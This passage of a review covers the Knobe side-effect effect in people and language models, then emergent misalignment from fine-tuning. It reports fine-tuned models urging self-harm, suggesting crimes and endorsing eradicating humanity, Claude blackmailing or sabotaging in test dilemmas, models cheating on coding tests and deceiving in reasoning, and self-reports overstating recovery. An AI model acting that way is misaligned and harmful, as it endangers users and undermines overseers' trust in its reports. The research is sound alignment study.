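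Holton's rule implies that a reader who knew everything the chairman was thinking would still call the harm intentional but not the help. If diagnosticity alone explained the asymmetry, it should disappear for that reader, who would have nothing left to infer. The chairman story states his attitude openly, so it is closer to the case that Holton's rule explains.

Holton's rule applies only to norms about what people ought to do, and the results for Proft's third planet are hard to reconcile with it. Participants did not themselves think that Snoj ought to choose yellow flowers just because everyone else did, but they still judged the blue ones more intentional. They did think the planet's other inhabitants would say he ought to, but this does not seem to explain the effect, because they thought the same about the planet where flowers simply are yellow, and the effect was absent there.

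### The chairman's deeper values

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, has proposed that people judging intent look beyond the agent's immediate aims to his lasting values. If a side effect fits those values, people see it as an expression of who he is and judge it intentional. Readers assume the chairman puts money above the environment, so harming it fits his values, while helping it looks like an accident.

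The experiment with good and bad agents supports this account. Participants judged harmful side effects more intentional when the agent was bad, and helpful ones more intentional when the agent was good. The blame model doesn't predict the result for helpful side effects, because there was nobody to blame for them.

But values can't be the whole explanation. Even when the agent was a good person, harm seemed much more intentional than help. If people judged intent only by whether the side effect fit the agent's values, a good person's help should have seemed at least as intentional as their harm. The agents' remark that they couldn't be concerned with the side effect may have outweighed the single sentence about their character.

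Diagnosticity may better explain what readers infer about the chairman from his words than how they infer intention from his act. He uses nearly the same words in both versions, but they reveal different things about him. Many decent executives might admit that they don't support a program for its environmental benefits, but few would say they don't care at all about doing damage. Readers may therefore think worse of him in the harm version, in which case the two stories differ in more than their outcome.

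### What the question conveys

The remaining explanations hold that the asymmetry comes from language. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued in 2004 that people rely on conversational implication, which is what a statement suggests beyond its literal meaning. "He didn't do it intentionally" usually works as an excuse, so people who think the chairman deserves blame may avoid saying it, even if they believe it is literally true. When the chairman has helped, there is no blame to excuse, so people answer the question literally.

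If people call the harm intentional only to condemn the chairman, the effect should vanish once they can condemn him in some other way. Lindauer and Southwood (2021), in *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, thought earlier attempts to show this had failed because they hadn't let people condemn him strongly enough. Some of their participants read the harm story and rated their agreement with a single statement that the chairman hadn't harmed the environment intentionally but had done so knowingly, was morally responsible and deserved blame. They agreed about as readily as readers of the help story agreed that he hadn't helped intentionally, which suggests that the effect came from the way the question was asked.

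Three critics replied in 2022 that people might accept the long statement for the sake of its second half. They tested this in three experiments with the harm story:

- In the first, 67 people ranked four statements that covered every combination of intention and responsibility. The statement that the chairman was responsible and had acted intentionally came first for 52%, and the one that he was responsible but hadn't acted intentionally came first for 21%.
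- In the second, 50 people rated all four statements, and 80% agreed with the one that affirmed both intention and responsibility.
- In the third, 54 people first rated whether he deserved blame and only then whether he had acted intentionally. Not one of them blamed him and denied the intention.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the conversational account, because participants could condemn the chairman as harshly as they liked without calling the harm intentional, and most still called it intentional. The third experiment is the weakest evidence, because denying intention right after assigning blame might feel like taking back some of the blame.

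In the second experiment, half of the people who rated all four statements agreed both that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally and that he hadn't. They may have been careless, but "intentionally" may also have two senses. In the narrow sense, people do something intentionally only if they want to do it or do it as a means to something else. In the wide sense, they only have to do it knowingly. Nichols and Ulatowski found in 2007 that people who said the chairman didn't act intentionally tended to mention his motives, while those who said he did tended to mention what he knew.

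Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020), in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, argue that the effect arises because people interpret the question differently for harm and for help. When the side effect is harmful, people take the question to be whether the agent acted intentionally, knowing that harm would follow. The chairman obviously did, since he started the program on purpose after the vice-president had warned him. People don't read the question about help this way. If they take it to be whether he acted in order to help, the answer is obviously no. Both answers would then be correct, because they answer different questions.

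Four experiments by Laurent and colleagues substantially supported this, and differences in how participants understood the question consistently helped explain their answers. They conclude that the asymmetry may reveal little about the concept of intention. Their explanation accounts well for the people who seemed to contradict themselves, but it doesn't explain why harm brings out one reading and help the other. An obvious possible explanation is that the two readings match what people need to know to assign blame or praise. Knowingly causing harm is usually enough to deserve blame, whereas praise for helping usually requires having meant to help.

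*Explaining the Knobe effect* makes a similar point about any account that says people use "intentionally" to express a moral judgment. People also hold the chairman responsible for harming the environment but not for helping it. If they are really judging his responsibility when they call the harm intentional, the asymmetry in responsibility needs explaining just as much as the original one.

A conference paper, *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”*, proposes an explanation based on the history of the word. In a large collection of American English, "intentionally" appeared 7,511 times, mostly alongside violence, deception and other wrongs. The adjective it modified most often was "misleading", and fewer than 10% of its uses were positive. The paper suggests that after years of hearing the word mostly in negative contexts, people find "intentionally harmed" natural and "intentionally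 helped" strange. The word may even be becoming a way to emphasize criticism.

The count alone doesn't show whether the word has a negative meaning, because people mostly ask about intention when something has gone wrong, so a neutral word could show the same pattern. People also judged growing blue flowers more intentional than growing yellow ones when everyone else chose yellow, though growing blue flowers isn't the kind of wrong that usually accompanies "intentionally". The asymmetry also appears with the word "know". Beebe and Buckwalter found in 2010 that people were more willing to say the chairman knew his program would harm the environment than that he knew it would help, although the vice-president had told him equally plainly in both versions.

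## Do language models show these asymmetries when they judge people in stories?

When researchers give language models the same stories and rating questions they give people, models fine-tuned as assistants usually rate harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, much as people do. It is less clear where this tendency comes from, or whether models share the asymmetries in judgments of character and trust.

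### Side effects before and after fine-tuning

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the same models before and after fine-tuning. They used 80 short stories from earlier research with people. In half of them, someone knowingly causes a harmful side effect without caring about it, and in the other half the side effect is helpful. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, although he knows it will kill babies. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

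The team collected 283 answers to each story from each model, to match the 283 participants in the earlier research. To vary the answers, they slightly changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The main tests used models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and further tests used smaller and larger models. The table shows average ratings.

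| Model | Pretrained: harm | Pretrained: help | Gap | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
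| Gemma, 27 billion | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

For comparison, 22 people who read 20 of the stories in a 2019 study gave average ratings of 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15. This gap is a rough benchmark because it comes from so few people and only a quarter of the stories.

Fine-tuning widened the gap in all six models. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, which is true of the Gemma models, but the larger Llama model had a slightly smaller gap than the smaller one. Fine-tuning also raised ratings of helpful side effects in every model except the largest. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models in the main tests rated helpful side effects about two points higher than people did, which is why their gaps were only about half as wide as the human gap.

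### Swapping activations between models

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to find where in the model the asymmetry arises. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer receives a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. It adds something to them and passes them on. Because the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same structure, researchers can move activations from one to the other. The procedure, called layer patching, has three steps:

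1. Run a story through the pretrained model and record the activations after a chosen layer.
2. Put them into the fine-tuned model at the same point, in place of its own.
3. Let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the job, and read off the rating.

The team repeated this for every layer. At the layer where patching worked best, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma. They conclude that the asymmetry is located in a few layers past the middle of the model, and that developers could remove it without retraining.

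The test shows only that the later fine-tuned layers don't produce the asymmetry when they start from the pretrained model's activations, not that one layer holds it. Activations accumulate, so a swap after layer 20 replaces everything the model has computed up to that point. Picking the smallest gap from dozens of layers also makes the result look cleaner than it would at a typical layer. The team reports the patched models' gaps but not the underlying ratings, which matter because a model that answered 5 to every story would also have a gap of zero.

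Patching may also have undone much more than a moral asymmetry. Raimondi and colleagues tested the patched models on four standard benchmarks and found that average scores changed by only about 1%. For Mistral, however, that average combines large changes in opposite directions. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, close to the pretrained model's 43%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53% to 59%, almost exactly the pretrained model's score. The patched Mistral had become much like the pretrained model, so we would expect the gap to disappear.

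### No asymmetry, or no use of the scale?

The pretrained models' average ratings were all between 3.5 and 5.6, for both harm and help. A model that picked numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average 5 for both, so it would also have no gap. Pretrained models have not been trained to answer questions, so their ratings may not have depended much on the stories.

Raimondi and colleagues did not run the simple check of having pretrained models rate cases that nobody disputes. If a model gives the same rating to a man who pushes someone downstairs and a man who trips and knocks someone down them, we can learn nothing from its equal ratings for side effects. The researchers also did not compare how probable the model makes "intentionally" and "unintentionally" as the next word of the story, which would avoid the need for numerical ratings.

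Two findings give some reason to expect a hidden asymmetry in language models. In the large collection of American English described earlier, "intentionally" appeared mostly alongside wrongs, and a model that predicts such text well should learn that association. The two largest pretrained Gemma models also showed a slight asymmetry in the same direction as people's.

However, when Raimondi and colleagues compared activations for harm stories and help stories, they found very little difference in the pretrained models and clear differences in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned ones. This is weak evidence about intention, because stories in which babies die differ from stories in which babies benefit in many other ways. A model has to represent some of those differences to predict what comes next, so if the measure detected almost none of them in the pretrained models, it may be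 too crude to detect a difference in judged intention.

A model's activations can also contain information that its answers don't show. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three fine-tuned models write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". The same models then read each message and said whether its author was warm or cold, or competent or incompetent. When the "user" asked ("What is your impression of me?"), the answers matched the original trait only 48% to 57% of the time, about chance, because the models nearly always gave the flattering answer. When the question was about a third person, the answers matched 60% to 81% of the time. But simple classifiers trained on the models' activations identified warmth with 80% to 90% accuracy and competence with 75% to 85%.

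The same method could show whether a pretrained model separates intended outcomes from unintended ones, and which group it puts harmful side effects in. Until someone tries it, it is unclear whether fine-tuning created the asymmetry or only taught the models to use a rating scale well enough to express one they already had.

### Familiar stories and the order of the answers

Studies of earlier models show that the format of a test can easily create or hide an asymmetry. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave the chairman story to a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and had it rate how much blame or praise he deserved on a seven-point scale from none to a lot. They later reversed the scale, so that "a lot" came first. The table shows how many of the 520 runs in each condition gave the highest rating.

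| Rating | "None" listed first | "A lot" listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the harm | 100% | 94% |
| Praise for the help | More than 99% | 4% |

The model blamed and praised the chairman equally with the first order, but with the second it blamed him heavily and hardly ever praised him. A study using only one order would have found either no asymmetry or an almost total one. When asked about praise, the model chose the last option in both orders, which suggests that its answer about blame was stable but its answer about praise was not.

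Park and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3.5 often gave the same answer on nearly every run, even to questions that divide people, which they call the "correct answer" effect. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues found it again in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), when they asked four models whether the chairman had acted intentionally and collected 100 responses from each. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro said yes every time he did harm and no every time he helped. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference.

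Almeida and colleagues conclude that models tend to exaggerate human effects, partly because their answers vary less. This need not mean that a model's asymmetry is stronger than a typical person's, because running one model a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. A model that always gave the majority's answer in Knobe's original experiment would call the harm intentional and the help unintentional every time, which would widen the gap from 59 percentage points to 100.

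*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* reports that models judging value statements and the sentiment of texts respond differently when they choose between two answers than when they use a continuous scale, and that they lean toward the negative. Almeida and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question and Raimondi and colleagues asked for a number, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable.

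Hundreds of papers discuss the chairman story, and many print it with the usual answers, so a model may reproduce a well-known result instead of judging the case. The stories about Bill and others are less famous, but they have been in print since 2015. Memorization alone can't explain why pretrained models showed almost no gap, because they had seen the same pretraining data as the fine-tuned models. It could still contribute if fine-tuning makes a model better at retrieving what it has memorized.

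#### Small changes of wording

Changing a story's meaning while keeping nearly all of its words can show whether a model relies on familiar text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts from earlier studies in this way. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, including Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate human participants, using about 10 million answers from 160 psychology experiments. The table gives four examples, with ratings from people and from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

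| Original act, and the change | People: original | People: changed | GPT-4o mini: original | GPT-4o mini: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him (changed to "shave him") | −2.94 | +0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (changed to "rats") | −2.78 | +1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win (changed to running in it to win) | −2.51 | +1.22 | −3.80 | −3.90 |
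| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner (changed to "its key") | +3.36 | −0.47 | +3.64 | +3.74 |

On the original items, the models' average ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.97 to 0.99). On the reworded items, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The rewording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, but moved GPT-4o mini's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25.

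Schröder and colleagues attribute this to training on text, which makes models likely to respond similarly to similar wording but does not guarantee that they will respond similarly to similar meanings. They conclude that a match between models and people on published items does not justify using models in place of human participants.

Their argument helps explain why changing "harm" to "help" in the chairman story reversed the answers of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, while changing "shame" to "shave" hardly affected GPT-4o mini's answers. Published discussions cover both versions of the chairman story, but few texts probably discuss the ethics of shaving an elder.

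The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the other two models. Their ratings of the original and reworded items were more closely correlated than people's were, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Some of the new items were bizarre, such as offering to help a neighbor paint his dog, and people disagreed widely about them. A model might treat "shave" as a typing error for "shame", although the instructions said that strange wording was deliberate. All four models are old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may well detect changes that these missed.

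### Good and bad acts by the same person

The negativity effect in impressions is clearest when someone has done both good and bad things. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, come closest to testing this in current models. They asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which of two people was morally better. At first, each person had done one act, drawn from a set of 229. Later, each had done two. They randomized the order of the people and of their acts, which guards against the problem that Park and colleagues found.

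The team turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and rise with each win and fall with each loss. The first stage produced a rating for each act, and the second produced one for each of 160 descriptions of a person who had done two acts. If a model judged people by adding up their acts, the sum of two acts' ratings would predict the rating of a person who had done both.

Adding the scores of the two acts predicted the rankings of the two-act descriptions fairly well, explaining 73% of the variation, but it failed in a consistent way. Zhang and colleagues compared people who had done one extremely good thing and one mildly bad thing with people who had done two mildly good things. The sums were nearly equal, but all ten models ranked the first group higher, by an average of 35 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Similarly,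 people who had done two mildly bad things ranked above people who had done one extremely bad thing and one mildly good thing.

This resembles Fiske's finding that people give extreme behavior more weight whether it is good or bad. It fits less well with negativity dominance, the idea that a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. In the first comparison, the mixture did better than two purely good acts with the same sum. But the bad act in that mixture was mild, and the negativity effect can also vanish in people when the misconduct is mild. A direct test would be to check whether people who have done something extremely good and something extremely bad rank lower than expected from their two acts.

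The models also agreed with one another more than people did. Some comparisons were between a person with an extreme virtue and a mild wrong and a person with two mild virtues. A group of 25 human participants split on five of these, while all ten models favored the same person in each.

#### The motives behind a good act

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) examined why models think someone did a good thing. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) judged a doctor who had discovered fraudulent billing. The doctor either kept quiet or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how much ratings on a six-point scale changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, with the smaller human group for comparison.

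| Rating of the doctor | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models rated a doctor's character higher when the doctor reported the fraud. People did not rate that doctor as wanting to help any more, and they were more inclined to suspect the doctor of wanting to do harm. The models gave much higher ratings for wanting to help and, on the whole, only slightly higher ones for wanting to do harm. In four of the five models, ratings for wanting to do harm were also less strongly related to ratings of the doctor's character than they were among people.

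Under the diagnosticity account, a model that doesn't attribute good acts to selfish motives should give those acts more weight and show a smaller negativity effect than people do. Wu and Dreher didn't test this, and reporting fraud is an unusual kind of good act because it harms the person reported. Their results do show that two raters can agree about someone's character but disagree about the motives that make an act informative.

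#### Who did it, and what they did

A study based on affect control theory suggests that acts have little effect on some models' impressions of events. In this sociological theory, an impression of an event depends on who does what to whom and on how far the event departs from cultural expectations. A professor praising a student, for example, fits expectations better than a stranger confronting a nurse. *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025) compares the theory's predictions with models' impressions of nearly 26,000 invented events. The models included GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

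The theory gives considerable weight to the act and the person it is done to, but most of the models in *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions* based their impressions mainly on who was acting. The study's abstract makes the stronger claim that the models are insensitive to context. If a model's impression of a professor hardly depends on what the professor does, a bad act can't affect that impression much more than a good one.

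Zhang and colleagues' results show that acts can strongly affect newer models' judgments. But their descriptions included only what a person had done, so the models had nothing else to judge by. Together, the two studies suggest that a negativity effect in models could depend on how much else a story says about the person. Tak also found that fine-tuning changed impressions inconsistently, moving some models further from the theory's predictions, whereas in the study by Raimondi and colleagues, fine-tuning widened the gap in every model.

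### Trust in honest and dishonest people

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five OpenAI and Google models with 1,000 people. The models and people read about someone who was high or low in competence, benevolence (goodwill toward others) and integrity, then made a decision that depended on trust, such as how much to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The table shows how strongly ratings of the person's competence and integrity correlated with trust in four of the five scenarios.

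| Decision | Competence: models | Competence: people | Integrity: models | Integrity: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loan | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.25 to 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Donation | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Guided trip | 0.40 to 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Babysitting | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.66 to 0.86 | 0.43 |

The models' decisions followed the descriptions more closely than people's did, especially when money was involved. Neither group clearly put integrity ahead of competence, so these decisions offer little support for moral primacy in models. In the fifth scenario, about trust in a senior manager, integrity had the strongest connection with trust for nearly all the models, as it did for people.

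People also showed a stronger halo effect, tending to see a competent person as kind and honest too, while the models kept the three qualities more separate. A model may therefore be less likely than a person to conclude that a dishonest accountant is also bad with figures. But other irrelevant facts affected the models' decisions. Most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description.

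The experiment can't show whether a model loses trust more easily than it gains it. It compared good descriptions with bad ones but had no neutral description to show how far each moved trust, and nobody in the stories changed. A test of Slovic's principle would need to establish a starting level of trust, then present closely matched good or bad news.

### The untested reversal for competence

No published study appears to have tested whether any language model shows the human reversal for competence, in which successes can count for more than failures. Zhang and colleagues used only moral acts. Lerman and Dover varied competence, but through general descriptions of a person rather than successes or failures. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude and GPT-4o rated a person in a story as both more immoral and more incompetent than human participants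 did, but that comparison doesn't show whether good or bad behavior counts for more.

Skowronski and Carlston's method would work well on a language model. A researcher could ask the model how likely honest and dishonest people are to keep a lost wallet, and how likely able and unable people are to solve a hard problem, then calculate likelihood ratios from the answers. In separate conversations, the researcher would ask for the model's impression of someone who kept one wallet and returned another, or who solved one problem and failed another. If keeping a wallet counted for more than returning one, solving a problem counted for more than failing one, and the ratios predicted the size of both differences, the model's impressions would follow the pattern that diagnosticity predicts. If the negative behavior counted for more in both cases, a simpler explanation would be more likely, such as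 a learned association between negative words and strong reactions.

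## Does fine-tuning on bad examples spread further than fine-tuning on good ones?

Fine-tuning gives a language model examples of its own conduct, or at least of the assistant whose replies it learns to write, whereas a story about a doctor or a chairman gives it evidence about someone else. Some researchers think a model generalizes from fine-tuning examples much as an observer generalizes from acts, by inferring what kind of character would produce them. If so, cue diagnosticity would predict that bad examples change a model's behavior more widely than good ones.

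In models that already behave well, bad examples usually do spread further. It is much less certain that diagnosticity is the reason.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with a program that had an undisclosed security hole. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

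*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that had an innocent educational purpose.

The size of the effect varies widely. Tennant, Timm and colleagues, in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, repeated the experiment with one training run and found that about 6% of the model's answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. In one such answer, the model said that as ruler of the world it would ban naps and make all food tasteless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Domingues and colleagues tried 13 sets of bad examples on eight open models. Some models changed a lot, but one of the newest, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because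 it has an unusual design and the fine-tuning method modified only some parts of it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared good examples with bad ones directly in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave each copy 44 questions designed to draw out misconduct. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

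Models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after fine-tuning on any of the sets of correct ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the work, quotes a model fine-tuned to give bad advice about car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model's first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

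### Inferring a character from examples

Many different changes to a model would make the example answers more likely. One would make the assistant write insecure code and leave its other behavior the same, while another would make it generally malicious, which would also lead it to write insecure code.

Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, favors the second possibility. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), he said that an assistant who is sneaky about Python but honest and kind about everything else would have a very strange personality that pretraining text rarely describes. Characters who are bad in general are common in that text, so training finds one of them more easily. OpenAI's summary gives a similar rule for predicting how a model will generalize, which is to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

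Bayes' rule expresses the idea compactly:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the assistant starts with a 98.9% probability of being helpful in everything, 1% of being malicious in everything, and 0.1% of being malicious only about code. A helpful assistant leaves a security hole without mentioning it in 1% of its programs, and either kind of malicious assistant does so in half. The table shows how these invented probabilities change.

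| Character | At the start | After one insecure program | After two | After one secure program instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful in everything | 98.9% | 64% | 3% | 99.4% |
| Malicious in everything | 1% | 32% | 88% | 0.5% |
| Malicious only about code | 0.1% | 3% | 9% | 0.05% |

Two insecure programs overturn the starting assumption, while a secure program barely affects it. The general villain stays ten times as probable as the narrow one no matter how many insecure programs follow, because both villains write insecure programs equally often. The general villain's advantage comes only from the starting probabilities, which is Evans's point.

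Wang and colleagues found evidence for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into simpler patterns. One pattern became much more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious people, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story. Adding the pattern to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced such answers. This shows that the pattern helps cause the behavior, but not that training produced it through anything like Bayes' rule.

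Evans also described an experiment with no bad acts in its data. His team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about one man's tastes and life, such as his favorite composer. All of them were true of Adolf Hitler, and the model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views. Many people like Wagner, so each fact alone is weak evidence of who the man is. But if each were just 20% more probable for Hitler than for someone else, and the facts were independent, all 90 together would be about 13 million times more probable for Hitler.

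What a model learned before fine-tuning also affects how it generalizes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them identically. The models generalized to different values depending on the documents. This fits the idea that an example is evidence for a character, since observers who start with different beliefs can infer different motives from the same good deed.

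### Models' descriptions of their own behavior

If fine-tuning changes the assistant's character, the change may also appear in the model's descriptions of itself. Betley and colleagues had shown in separate work that models fine-tuned to write insecure code or make risky choices could describe these tendencies, although the training data contained no descriptions of them.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such self-descriptions change as a model's behavior gets worse and then improves. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then on the same questions with correct answers. At each stage they measured how harmful each model's replies to provocative prompts were, how often it chose harmful intentions in hypothetical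 situations, and how harmful it rated itself. The table shows averages for the three sizes, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Original models | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-rated harm | Near 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The models' self-descriptions changed in the right direction both times, but they were less accurate after fine-tuning on correct answers. The two smaller models then described themselves as largely reformed but still gave harmful replies, so anyone relying on those descriptions would have overestimated the recovery.

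None of this shows that a model's description of itself causes its behavior, because fine-tuning could change both separately. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether it does in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on statements that a misaligned copy had made about itself. The new copy became at least as misaligned as one fine-tuned on the original bad examples.

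But Tagade and colleagues doubt that misaligned models adopt a coherent bad character. When they asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, most of the misaligned ones gave many different answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer correctly. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning destabilizes the aligned character without replacing it with an equally definite one.

### Emergent alignment

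Emergent alignment, the reverse of emergent misalignment, is a broad improvement in behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of good examples. In one small experiment, a Llama model with a billion parameters was fine-tuned on 6,000 answers to questions about medical ethics. GPT-4o had written the answers, following four standard principles of bioethics. The model's alignment score on questions about environmental policy then rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples had failed.

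The gain may have had little to do with ethics. GPT-4o also graded the results, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. The original model tended to list pros and cons without answering, and the fine-tuned one more often kept to the question. In a companion test, the same kind of model learned from its own replies to everyday requests, and its score on a different set of questions rose by 11 points, more than twice the gain from bioethics.

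Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tested good examples on a larger scale. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which, working on its own, it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of the tests. The team then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, and it still misbehaved in 15%.

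Examples with explicit ethical reasoning worked much better, reducing the rate to about 3%. A smaller set in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas did too. Although that set was less like the test, the model trained on it also did better on a wider check for misconduct than models trained on dilemmas close to the test.

Diagnosticity could explain this. In many of the plain examples, the assistant ignored a chance to misbehave, which a principled assistant might do, but so might one that hadn't noticed the chance. An assistant that explains why blackmail is wrong is much more likely to be principled. However, the explanations also gave the model more text about ethics to learn from, which could have helped even if the model inferred nothing about character.

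The strongest evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that a grader scores highly. The team replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one trained only on the usual data on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were statistically reliable.

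A related experiment trained a model for good traits using conversations from many subjects. A control used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness. It brought no reliable improvement, so the conversations alone can't explain the gains. The model trained for good traits refused more requests, but refusals alone can't explain the gains either, because it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team compared only questions that both models had answered.

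Other attempts to train good behavior have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, in realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored much like one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

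### The ceiling problem

A model that already behaves well can become much worse but only slightly better. Tennant and colleagues suggest this is one reason secure code didn't improve the models in the original experiment. The same limit applies to their own experiment, in which they trained one model on 3,000 insecure programs marked with one tag and 3,000 secure programs marked with another. The tag for insecure code later brought out misaligned answers, while the tag for secure code didn't improve the model's answers, which were already good.

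The health training results show how much the room for improvement matters. The last column of the table gives each gain as a share of the largest possible gain, assuming a perfect score is 100.

| Test | Usual training | Health training | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 31% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 | 6.8 | 17% |
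| Avoiding broad misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 | 3.7 | 23% |
| Alignment questions | 94.0 | 98.3 | 4.3 | 72% |

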